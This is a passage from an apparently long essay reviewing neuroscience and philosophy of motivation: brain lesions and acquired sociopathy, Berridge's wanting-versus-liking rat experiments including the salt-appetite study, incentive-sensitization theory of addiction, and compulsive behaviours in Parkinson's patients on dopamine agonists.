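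*The origins of evil* also casts doubt on a single network. It analysed the same 17 lesions using brain scans of people performing tasks instead of resting, and found that the lesions' maps overlapped by at most 29.4 per cent. The shared network is therefore a tentative finding. It is much more certain that the lesions are scattered, because that does not depend on the method of analysis.

### What a network would mean for a goal module

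If the network is real, there could still be a goal module, because a module could be spread across several regions. The schoolteacher's case even looks a little like a change to such a module, since the tumour altered his conduct but left his moral reasoning intact.

But a goal module would also have to be separate from what the person knows, and the network Darby and colleagues describe overlaps with regions that people use to understand other minds, which is a kind of knowledge. In the review by Scarpazza and colleagues, most patients whose moral judgment was known had lost some of it. The tumour also affected only a few kinds of behaviour, and nothing suggests that it replaced the schoolteacher's other aims in life. These cases fit a brain in which many connected regions help to turn knowledge into conduct, so that damage at different points can disrupt the process.

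### How striking cases reach print

This evidence is narrow. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, a survey of published cases, found 85 people who had developed lasting antisocial behaviour after brain damage, excluding patients with dementia. The damage affected both sides of the brain in 48 of them and one side in 37.

| Side of the damage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Right only | 25 | 1 |
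| Left only | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 34 | 14 |

The survey concludes that damage to the right side matters most in men. But it includes only people who became antisocial, so it cannot show how risky any particular lesion is. It also reports that some patients with extensive frontal damage on both sides did not become antisocial.

The people in the survey also differ greatly. Franz Binz, a furrier, was cheerful and kind until he fell from a high window, after which he enjoyed tormenting other hospital patients. A retired secretary became depressed, anxious and tactless after a stroke. The survey's definition of sociopathy requires lasting disregard for other people's rights, but not callousness, so its cases are better evidence that brain damage can change conduct than that it can remove concern for others.

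Doctors are more likely to write up a patient whose behaviour changes dramatically than one who recovers quietly. Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist at Oxford, raised this problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*. His team's review of 35 studies, with 1,288 participants, most often found no difference in the amount of grey matter between violent people and others. The schoolteacher's case is an extreme example of this selection. In the Associated Press report on him, carried by CBS News, Patrick Kelly, who headed neurosurgery at New York University's medical centre, said he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but never seen one turn anybody into a paedophile.

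## Wanting and liking in rats

Brain injuries and tumours usually damage several abilities at once, and researchers can't choose where they occur. With rats, researchers can change one chemical in a small region, or one bodily need, and then check separately what the animal has learned, what it pursues and what it enjoys. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan have used such experiments to argue that wanting can occur without liking. They use "wanting", or incentive salience, for the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and "liking" for the pleasure of consuming the reward.

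### Measuring pleasure and pull

Berridge's group uses facial reactions to measure how much a rat likes a taste. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge explain in *Dissecting components of reward* (2009) that newborn babies, apes, monkeys, rats and mice lick their lips or push out their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers pump a liquid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, film its face and count the reactions in slow motion. The rat does not have to seek the liquid, so the count does not depend on how much the rat wants it. Hunger and learned aversions change the reactions to a given taste, so the reactions depend on more than whether the liquid is sweet.

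The claim that the rat feels pleasure is an inference. Berridge and colleagues write "liking" in quotation marks because such reactions can occur without any conscious feeling, even in people.

Researchers measure wanting in several ways. The simplest is to record how much an animal eats. Another is to see whether it approaches, and sometimes nibbles, a cue that comes before a reward. A third is to measure how hard it works for a reward. A rat learns that pressing a lever earns sugar and, in separate sessions, that a certain sound comes before free sugar. The researchers then play the sound but give no sugar, because sugar could teach the rat something new during the test. If the rat presses the lever more during the sound, the cue has increased its motivation. *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* points out that the test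 needs careful design because the rat can also use the sound to predict which reward is coming.

Rats can differ in wanting even when a cue predicts food equally well for all of them. When a lever slides out of the wall just before food arrives, some rats rush to it and gnaw it, while others go straight to the food tray. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) describe a study in which the lever's appearance substantially raised dopamine release only in the rats that it attracted.

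### Dopamine, opioids and the hot spots

Dopamine is central to reward. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested whether it produces pleasure by reviewing the evidence and studying rats that had lost almost all their dopamine. These rats did not seek food, but their faces still showed pleasure when something sweet entered their mouths. They concluded that neither pleasure nor learning about rewards requires dopamine. Other researchers dispute the part about learning, because the firing of dopamine neurons closely resembles a reward prediction error.

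A rat with almost no dopamine also has trouble moving, which might be why it does not look for food. Experiments that raise dopamine help to rule out this explanation. When researchers injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, into the nucleus accumbens, rats pressed a lever harder for sugar. They did so only while the sugar cue was present, whereas a general boost to movement would have increased pressing between cues too. The rats' faces showed no more pleasure at the taste of sugar than before. A genetic mutation that leaves more dopamine between neurons also increases wanting without increasing liking.

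Only a few chemicals have been shown to increase liking, and only in small areas that Berridge's group calls hedonic hot spots. One hot spot, about a cubic millimetre in volume, takes up less than a tenth of the nucleus accumbens. When the researchers injected it with a drug that acts on opioid receptors, rats showed two to three times as many pleasure reactions to sugar. Another is in the back half of the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. The systems that produce wanting are larger and easier to activate. They include the dopamine neurons of the midbrain and their targets. Injecting the same opioid drug almost anywhere in the nucleus accumbens makes rats eat more.

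The hot spots affect more than pleasure, since the drug doubles eating there as well. At a nearby "cold spot," the drug makes rats eat more but reduces their pleasure reactions. Wanting can therefore rise while liking falls, and in rats without dopamine, wanting nearly disappears while liking remains. Because each can decrease without the other, these results address Teuber's worry that one-sided evidence might only show that one ability is more fragile.

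Some sites in the rat's nucleus accumbens produce desire or fear depending on the surroundings. Berridge and colleagues report that researchers could switch a site from one to the other by moving a rat from a comfortable home environment to a brightly lit one with loud rock music. So the separation of wanting and liking does not mean that the rat brain has permanent modules for desire and pleasure.

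### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The strongest evidence that wanting can change while knowledge stays the same comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who co-wrote the 1998 review.) Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever slid out of one wall with a sound, and then a pump squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever was followed by nothing.

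The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and ignored the third one. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they showed the rats the levers again without any liquid, so the rats could not learn that salt now tasted good. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever did not change, so the injections had not just made them more active or keener on levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to find another lever attractive.

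Later that day the rats tasted the salt water again and showed about 40 times as many pleasure reactions to it as before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the salt water since the test day.

The injections changed the rats' bodily state but not what they had learned about the lever, that intense saltiness follows it. However, the experiment does not separate wanting from liking, because salt hunger increases both. Most of the rats even licked their lips or paws at the sight of the salt lever, before any salt arrived.

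How the brain produces this change is less clear. In a separate group of 21 rats divided among four conditions, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. When salt-hungry rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose by 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens and also rose in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Salt hunger without the lever had a smaller effect. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left salt appetite intact. Dopamine neurons may respond to the change without causing it.

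### A formula for wanting

The idea that bodily states change how strongly cues motivate behavior is older than the experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivating power of their rewards, and Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on needs such as hunger.

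The formula for reward prediction error cannot explain why the rats approached the salt lever at once. They had learned a negative V(s) for it, and V(s) changes only when events turn out better or worse than expected. The rats should have kept avoiding the lever until they had tasted the salt again. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) therefore separate the value that an animal has learned from the pull that a cue has at this moment:

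Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) (read "V tilde") is the cue's pull, and r is the learned value of the reward it brings to mind. The factor κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. When that state is the same as it was during learning, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. A relevant need raises κ, and having had enough of the reward lowers it. Each kind of reward has its own κ, so salt hunger raises the κ for salt but does not change the κ for sugar.

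Suppose a rat has learned a value of −1.3 for the salt lever and 1.3 for the sugar lever. Nothing follows either reward, so the last term is 0. The injections raise κ for salt from 1 to 5, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6.

| Lever | Learned value | Pull before injection | κ after injection | Pull after injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −1.3 | −1.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Sugar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
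| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The salt lever now attracts the rat, although nothing in the "learned value" column has changed. If κ were about 13.5, the salt lever would attract the rat as strongly as the sugar lever does.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler version for cases in which a reward becomes more or less attractive but does not change from bad to good. There κ multiplies r:

Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)

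This version would not work for salt. Multiplying −1.3 by 5 gives −6.5, so the lever would repel the rat even more. A negative κ would reverse the sign, but it would also make the nastiest of several salt solutions the most attractive and leave the mildest almost neutral. Adding log κ raises the value of every solution by the same amount and keeps their order.

The multiplying version fits an experiment in which rats learned that one cue came before another, and that sugar followed the second. If r is 1 and γ is 0.9, the earlier cue has a pull of 0.9, because no sugar comes directly after it, and the later cue has a pull of 1. If amphetamine raises κ to 3, the later cue's pull rises to 3 and the earlier cue's stays at 0.9. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the earlier cue, which was the first sign that sugar was coming. After amphetamine, or weeks after repeated large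 doses of it, their response shifted towards the later cue, starting the first time that cue appeared in the test. The response to the sugar itself did not change.

The formula describes how the pull changes but does not explain how the brain computes the change, as Berridge accepts. He and Dayan argue that the rats must have remembered the lever's outcome as salty, not just as bad. If salt water and bitter water were equally unpleasant, a rat that had stored only their value could not know which lever to approach when it needed salt. The κ for salt must therefore act on information that a stored value does not contain. But the rat may not need its cortex for this, since rats without a neocortex (most of the cortex) can still change their response to a cue for salt when they become salt-hungry.

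### Rats that have to taste first

Other experiments seem to contradict the salt result. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews research on incentive learning, or learning how good a reward is in a particular bodily state. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. Thirsty rats should prefer the lever, but these rats pressed it no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty before the test pressed the lever more.

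*Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study by Bernard Balleine that found the same result with hunger. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. When he later made some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the others. Only rats that had already eaten the food while hungry pressed more. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* extends the finding to mice and links the updating of value to the orbitofrontal cortex.

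The rats in the Dead Sea experiment only had to react to a cue, while Balleine's had to choose an action for the sake of its result. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, salt-hungry rats also failed to work for salt until they had tasted it in that state, so the kind of reward does not explain the difference in behavior.

Steven Byrnes thinks the key factor is how soon the reward arrives. In his account, the innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a rule such as "if short of salt, salt is good". These circuits don't recognize levers, so they depend on learned circuits to signal that salt is coming. In the Dead Sea experiment the squirt came immediately after the lever, so this learned signal was strong. After the injections the signal was the same, but the innate circuits responded to it differently.

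A rat that has to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap is several steps from the drink. Byrnes thinks that specific predictions, such as an expected taste, fade quickly over that delay. A more general prediction that things will go well reaches further ahead, but it comes from past experience, and the rat has never drunk sugar solution while thirsty. Its learned circuits predict the drink and its innate circuits respond to thirst, so its brain contains all the information it needs, but the two sets of circuits do not connect.

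An accidental result in Balleine's 1992 study supports this. Rats that had trained while hungry and took the test while full kept pressing the lever, but they rarely opened the flap to the food. Opening the flap was one step from eating, and being full reduced it even though the rats had not tasted the food in that state. The smell of food near the flap could have caused the difference, but a similar pattern appeared in a later experiment that varied the distance from the reward more systematically.

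Anthony Dickinson, who worked with Balleine, had a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he came near the stalls, and he gagged when he tasted the fruit.

Dayan and Berridge mention another proposed explanation, in which a rat can work out the new value of a drink but is unsure of it in an unfamiliar state, so it follows old habits until tasting the drink removes the doubt. Byrnes also admits that the salt result might have a simpler cause. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point, noticed that salty food tasted better then, and generalised from that. Robinson and Berridge designed the experiment to exclude this, but it is hard to be certain about a rat's whole history.

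### Liking as a first guess

Berridge's experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately, but do not explain why an animal would need both. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, proposes an answer in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022). An animal's gut takes a long time to establish whether a meal was nutritious. By then the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to learn which action led to the nutrition. On Dayan's account, the pleasure of a sweet taste is an early estimate of the food's worth, which the brain can cancel if later signals from the gut contradict it.

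He expresses this by adding a term to the prediction error, here without discounting:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

The function φ (phi) is the estimate from taste, and a rise in φ is the moment of pleasure. Suppose a rat first tries a calorie-free sweetener when every V is 0. When the rat tastes it, φ rises from 0 to 2, so δ is 2 and the rat starts to value whatever led to the sweetener. When digestion ends and no nutrients have arrived, φ falls back to 0, r is 0 and δ is −2. Over repeated meals, learning carries this loss back to the first taste, where it cancels the gain. If a food's sweetness and nutrients both equal 1, φ rises by 1 at the first taste. When the nutrients arrive, r is 1 and φ falls by 1, so δ is 0 and no correction is needed.

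In Dayan's simulation, a very sweet food without nutrients became attractive quickly and then lost all its value. A nutritious food that was not sweet gained value slowly and ended up the most attractive. Nobody had run this exact experiment with animals when he wrote, but others had let animals lick one liquid while a tube delivered another to the stomach. What reached the stomach affected long-run consumption more than the taste did.

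Dayan therefore agrees with Berridge that liking and wanting are separate, but he treats them as an early and a late estimate of the same thing. One difficulty is that the early estimate would have to last until digestion is complete, and the brain would have to remember which food it belonged to. When animals eat two kinds of pellet less than two minutes apart, they often credit the wrong one. The theory also does not easily explain why an animal would keep wanting something that neither tastes good nor benefits it, as can happen in addiction.

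### From salt to moral values

The rats in the salt experiment knew a fact about the world, that salt follows the lever. Rats do not know values the way the anthropologist knows the code of honour, so their case is closer to that of the coffee drinker and the man who dislikes coffee, who know the same things about the café. The experiment also shows that one animal can go from repulsion to attraction without learning anything new, so knowing what an action or object will bring does not determine how much it motivates the animal.

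Salt hunger is also the nearest thing so far to a goal module. Two drugs gave the rats a new goal, apparently without changing what they had learned. But evolution had prepared the rats for this goal, as it had for hunger and thirst. No known hormone makes a person honest, and people have to learn what honesty is before it can motivate them. The salt experiment does not show how a learned idea like this could become a goal in its own right.

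Wanting in Berridge's sense also differs from caring. The pull of a cue rises when the cue appears and fades soon after it goes, while someone who cares about honesty will plan to avoid having to lie next week. Berridge and colleagues distinguish incentive salience from ordinary desires that involve explicit goals, which they think depend more on the cortex. A strong pull can work against what a person cares about. Pleasure is not a good test of caring either. Someone who returns a lost wallet may not enjoy it and may wish they could keep the money, yet return it because it belongs to someone else.

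The rats that had to taste the drink first are more like the tourist who does not know the local custom than the anthropologist who does not care about it, because they would have worked for the drink if they had known how good it would be. Someone could explain the custom to the tourist in one sentence, but a rat has to taste the drink to learn how good it is.

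## Addiction

People often return to a drug after months or years without it, and some no longer expect to enjoy it much. For most of the twentieth century, the standard explanation of addiction was that people first take a drug for pleasure and later, as their bodies adapt, to avoid withdrawal. This does not explain relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Terry Robinson and Berridge (1993) proposed instead that addiction is mainly a disorder of wanting. Their incentive-sensitization theory builds on Berridge's finding that wanting and liking are separate in rats, and applies it to people.

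### How wanting could outgrow liking

Repeated use weakens some effects of a drug, which is called tolerance. Other effects grow stronger, especially when there are gaps between doses, and this is called sensitization. A rat that has had amphetamine several times moves around more after the same dose than it did at first, and its brain releases more dopamine. Sensitization can last for months or years after the final dose, and some animals are much more prone to it than others.

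Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, combine this finding with Berridge's claim that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. If drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive, a vulnerable person will want the drug more and more, even if the pleasure stays the same or falls. Robinson and Berridge at first believed, like most of their colleagues, that dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, a sensitized user would enjoy the drug more and could take less of it, which is not what happens in addiction.

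Most people who try drugs do not become addicted, and the theory is about the vulnerable minority who do. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. Fewer than 4 per cent of patients whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain go on to problematic use.

Even in that minority, the dopamine system over-reacts only when the person meets a cue, such as a place where they used to take the drug, or vividly imagines taking it. Stress or excitement can make the reaction stronger. The effect of a cue also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when smoking is impossible, but start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

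Withdrawal and tolerance usually fade within days or weeks, but sensitization persists. Tolerance can also temporarily hide sensitization. Rats that have taken cocaine for six or more hours a day may show no sensitization just after they stop but show it 30 days later. Similarly, craving can be stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days. A patient who encounters no drug cues in a clinic may therefore leave feeling well, then feel a strong urge on first walking through their old neighbourhood.

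Suppose a drug has a learned value of 2 and nothing further follows it. By the previous section's formula, if sensitization raises κ from 1 to 3, the pull of the drug's cue rises from 2 to 6, but the learned value stays at 2. Blog of the APA (2025) contrasts this with a theory in which addiction is a disorder of learning. Normally the prediction error shrinks to 0 once a reward is fully expected, but a drug that releases dopamine directly would produce a positive error every time. If each dose adds an error of 1, and the learner moves V by a tenth of the error, V rises from 2 to 6 in forty doses and keeps rising. The learning theory therefore implies that an addicted person's brain overestimates the drug, while Robinson and Berridge's theory allows the estimate to be accurate and the pull still excessive.

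### Evidence from people

Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure dopamine release in a living person. Researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so the more of it the brain releases, the less tracer attaches. Weidenauer, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *On the relationship of first-episode psychosis to the amphetamine-sensitized state*, scanned 28 healthy volunteers who had taken stimulants fewer than five times, if ever. Each had one scan without amphetamine and one after a modest dose. They took two more doses over the next few days, waited two to four weeks, and repeated both scans. The same dose now released significantly more dopamine, up to 60 per cent more in the ventral striatum, and the volunteers felt its effects more strongly. The study had no placebo group, so growing familiarity with the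 procedure might explain part of the change.

Leyton (2022), in *Does stimulant drug–induced sensitization occur in primates?*, found six studies that gave healthy people at least three amphetamine doses of about 20 milligrams or more. All six reported stronger behavioural effects with repetition, such as more energy. Leyton also counts all three studies of dopamine release after repeated doses as positive, but one of them provides weaker evidence. Booij, Welfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine cross-sensitization between psychostimulant drugs and stress in healthy male volunteers*, gave amphetamine to eight men and a placebo to nine, and measured how much dopamine they released during a stressful arithmetic test. A point-by-point map of the striatum showed a larger response after amphetamine, but a comparison of whole regions did not confirm it. Leyton does not include a conference poster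 by van Gorsel, *Exploring Psychomotor Sensitization in Healthy Volunteers Following Repeated Amphetamine Exposure*, in which amphetamine improved performance on a set of tests each time, but the improvement did not increase with repeated doses.

These volunteers were not addicted, so the studies support only the first step of the theory, that repeated doses can make the dopamine system more responsive. *Prelude to Passion* (Childress, Ehrman and colleagues, 2008) tested responses to cues in 22 men who were in treatment for cocaine use and had used it for almost 16 years on average. In a brain scanner, the men saw cocaine-related pictures for 33 milliseconds each. A neutral picture immediately followed each one for nearly half a second, and the men noticed only the neutral one. The cocaine pictures still increased activity in the amygdala, the ventral striatum and the ventral pallidum.

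Two days later, eleven of the men took a test of how positively they reacted to the same pictures when the pictures were visible. Those with stronger brain responses reacted more positively, with a correlation of 0.92. This figure is probably too high, because it comes from only eleven people and from the part of the brain where the correlation was strongest. The study also had no comparison group without a history of cocaine use.

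Behavior is more direct evidence of wanting than brain activity is. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to affect the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

The best evidence that wanting and liking change differently over time comes from drinkers. For *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder* (2021), King, Vena and colleagues gave 190 young adults a large dose of alcohol in the laboratory, and repeated the session five and ten years later. According to Leyton, 163 people took part in all three sessions, and 39 of them developed an alcohol use disorder. In those 39, wanting rose over the ten years while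 liking stayed high and steady.

But UChicago Medicine's *Increase in pleasurable effects of alcohol over time may predict alcohol use disorder* reports that the people who enjoyed alcohol most at the start were more likely to become addicted, and that the addicted group still reported liking it most ten years later. Pleasure may help explain who becomes addicted, even if it does not explain why their wanting grows. Robinson and Berridge reply that their theory never required liking to fall, although they accept some blame for the misunderstanding because a figure in their 1993 paper showed it falling.

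Rats provide a more extreme case. Most rats avoid an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. When researchers stimulated a rat's amygdala each time it encountered the rod, the rat kept going back to touch it, even climbing over a barrier. The stimulation did not seem to make the shocks pleasant. Robinson and Berridge think that people with a few extreme addictions may also want something they do not like at all.

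### Weak dopamine responses in addicted people

If the theory is right, people who are already addicted should release more dopamine than others when they take a stimulant. Leyton reports that studies of people addicted to cocaine or amphetamine most often find that they release no more dopamine than healthy people, and sometimes significantly less. Some researchers conclude that addiction involves a shortage of dopamine. They also point to brain scans that show fewer dopamine receptors in addicted people.

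Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may make the receptors disappear, as neurons adapt to repeated surges of dopamine. They think the weak release is often caused by the laboratory setting, which users do not associate with drugs. They cite a study in which cocaine users prepared the drug with their usual equipment and showed sensitized dopamine responses. Leyton adds that drug cues reliably trigger dopamine release in people addicted to stimulants. In one study, cocaine users also released more dopamine than healthy volunteers when they unexpectedly received a stimulant.

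This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can always attribute a weak response to the wrong setting. A better test would be to give the same addicted people the same dose in a familiar setting and in a neutral one. Booij and colleagues list other possible explanations for the weak responses, including traits that existed before the addiction, long-lasting effects of withdrawal, and a shift from dopamine to other chemical systems. Leyton, who supports the theory, calls the evidence for sensitized dopamine release in addicted people only modest.

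### Rival explanations

Everitt and Robbins (2016), in *Drug Addiction*, argue that drug use begins as a deliberate action, becomes a habit and ends as a compulsion. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described such a habit in 1935. He was telling a visitor that the apple he had just eaten was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Habits like this take over when attention lapses, but an addicted person often has to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price, which requires new solutions every day. Habit theorists have therefore proposed that addictive habits have a special "must do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge think this quality is excessive wanting under another name, though Robbins has suggested it may be a rationalisation rather than a motive.

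In a theory associated with George Koob, people with addictions take drugs mainly to relieve withdrawal. Koob and Le Moal (1997), in *Drug Abuse*, describe a spiral in which the brain's reward systems become increasingly disordered. In later versions, each dose triggers an opposing process that grows with repetition, so the user feels worse between doses and takes the drug for relief. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for this reason, and that withdrawal can itself increase wanting. But cocaine users who stop often have only mild, short-lived symptoms, and relapse is common among people who no longer feel any distress. The two theories partly overlap, because Koob and Le Moal also gave sensitization a role in the spiral.

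Others regard addiction as a kind of choice. Lewis (2011) summarises Gene Heyman's argument that people can stop taking drugs by deciding to, whereas nobody can get rid of cholera that way. Heyman compares addiction to other choices in which an immediate reward outweighs a larger benefit later. Many people who misuse drugs in their twenties stop by their thirties or forties, and some treatment programmes reward abstinence with money. Lewis objects that Heyman ignores what the brain contributes to such choices. The philosopher Hanna Pickard also denies that craving is irresistible, and thinks that cues are only one of several reasons people crave drugs.

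Robinson and Berridge agree that addicted people respond to incentives and can often resist. They call addiction a "motivational compulsion", which works through a person's choices and does not override them. Even a small weakness can lead to a relapse, because someone who has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge has only about a 5 per cent chance of resisting 300 in a row. Holton and Berridge (2014) take a similar middle position, arguing that people cannot control how their dopamine system reacts but may have some control over how it affects what they do.

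### Whether craving is a real desire

An addicted woman may know exactly what the drug is doing to her and be able to warn a younger user about it. She may get little pleasure from it and sincerely want to stop, yet still feel the pull when she passes the bar. Her wanting no longer follows what she knows or her evaluation, meaning her considered judgment of what is worth having. EVR had the opposite problem, because what he knew no longer motivated him enough.

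A person with an addiction who takes a longer route home to avoid the bar cares about stopping. She is more like the villager who runs from the duel than like the anthropologist. Addiction is therefore poor evidence that people can understand a value without caring about it. It is better evidence that people can act against a value they care about, because repeated drug use can strengthen the motive to use the drug without changing what they judge to be good.

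Her behaviour could still suggest that she cares more about the drug than about anything else. Suppose she steals from her mother to pay for it. Whether the theft shows that she cares little about her mother depends partly on whether her craving is a real desire. Philosophers have doubted that every urge to act is a desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he doesn't enjoy it and can give no reason for doing it. It seems odd to say that this man wants the radios on.

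Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define desire in a way that avoids this problem. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains that, in their theory, desiring something for its own sake means that the brain's learning system treats it as a reward when it arrives. In the formula for the prediction error, desire corresponds to r, the reward received, and not to V, the reward expected. They hold that addiction inflates only the expectation. If the drug delivers a reward of 2 but the brain predicts 6, then the woman's desire for it has a strength of 2, and the rest of the force behind her action is not desire. Arpaly and Schroeder judge people by the desires that their actions express, so they would blame her less than a thief whose desire for the money had a strength of 6.

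Pober objects that a desire must move people before they get what they want, but r comes only afterwards. He imagines a man who loved a chocolate bar as a child, buys one decades later with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that he never wanted the bar, only a taste he wrongly expected it to have. Pober thinks he plainly wanted the bar, and therefore identifies desire with the expected reward. On this view, the woman's whole craving is a desire, and Arpaly and Schroeder's reason for blaming her less fails, though there may be other reasons to blame her less.

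Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected this option because desires, unlike predictions, cannot be true or false. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow, but call for different responses. If the day is cloudy, the person should give up the belief, but the desire would be a reason to change the weather if they could.

Both sides assume that addiction makes the brain expect too much reward. Pober acknowledges that he has translated Berridge and Robinson's findings into these terms and that they interpret the findings differently. In incentive-sensitization theory, the expected reward can stay at 2 while κ raises the pull to 6. Unless Pober treats the pull itself as a kind of expectation, the extra 4 would then not count as desire on his theory either, and the woman's theft would again be weaker evidence of how much she cares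 for her mother.

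## Drugs and brain stimulation that change what patients want

People who become addicted usually chose to start taking the drug, so part of its pull may have existed before it changed their brains. But doctors prescribe dopamine drugs to patients with Parkinson's disease to help them move. The disease kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which leaves people slow, stiff and often shaky. The brain turns levodopa, the standard medicine, into dopamine. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take these drugs also start to want different things.

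### Compulsive behaviour on dopamine agonists

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients about gambling, sex, shopping and binge eating, and published the full survey in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they chose patients at random from scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada, and a manufacturer supported the study. The medical news site MDedge reported these figures from an earlier conference presentation:

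| Compulsive behaviour | Patients on a dopamine agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of these | 17% | 7% |

Among 100 patients on an agonist, about ten more had a compulsive behaviour than among 100 patients not on one. But doctors had decided who got an agonist, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age.

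Two other findings suggest that the drugs are at least partly responsible. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, reports that the risk rose with the dose of agonist. The disease alone seems to have little effect. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports on 103 patients who had not yet taken any Parkinson's medicine. On screening questionnaires, 18 showed signs of a compulsive behaviour, about the same rate as healthy people, and none met the formal criteria for a disorder.

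The survey figures may be too low, because patients tend to underreport these problems. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites a long-term study in which more than half of patients on agonists had impaired impulse control at some point within five years.

Individual cases show the timing better than a survey can. *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) described eleven Mayo Clinic patients who had recently become compulsive gamblers, all of whom were taking an agonist at a normal dose. Seven began gambling compulsively within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose. Psychiatric News' *Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?* reports that the doctors followed up eight of the eleven, and that all eight lost the urge to gamble once they reduced or stopped the drug.

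One of them, a 63-year-old whom the article calls George, used to visit casinos about four times a year and never exceeded the limit he set himself. On the agonist he felt an "incredible compulsion" to gamble two or three times a week. When he abruptly stopped taking the drug, the urge faded within two days, "like a light switch being turned off".

George's urges came and went with the drug, much as the schoolteacher's did with his tumour. Eleven cases from one clinic, without a comparison group, are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the survey's results.

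### What the patients thought of their new desires

George gambled even when he "logically knew it was time to quit". His knowledge seems to have been intact, and he still cared somewhat about stopping, so he resembles the villager who runs from the duel.

Other patients do not seem to have minded their new desires. Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, interviewed nine Parkinson's patients whose sexual desire had increased sharply after the disease began. All nine had noticed the change and blamed it mainly on their medicines. Only three felt they had no control over it. Six said their new desires fit their personal values, and some wished they had been more sexually active before. Yet most said the change had harmed their lives overall, often by harming their marriages.

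If the six were right about themselves, the drugs had strengthened a desire they already approved of without changing what they cared about. But the drugs may also have changed their standards, or the patients may have been trying to justify what they were doing. Nobody had asked them about their values before the illness, so the interviews cannot show which explanation is correct. Only nine of the 33 patients the researchers had identified took part, and people who are ashamed of such a change may be less willing to discuss it.

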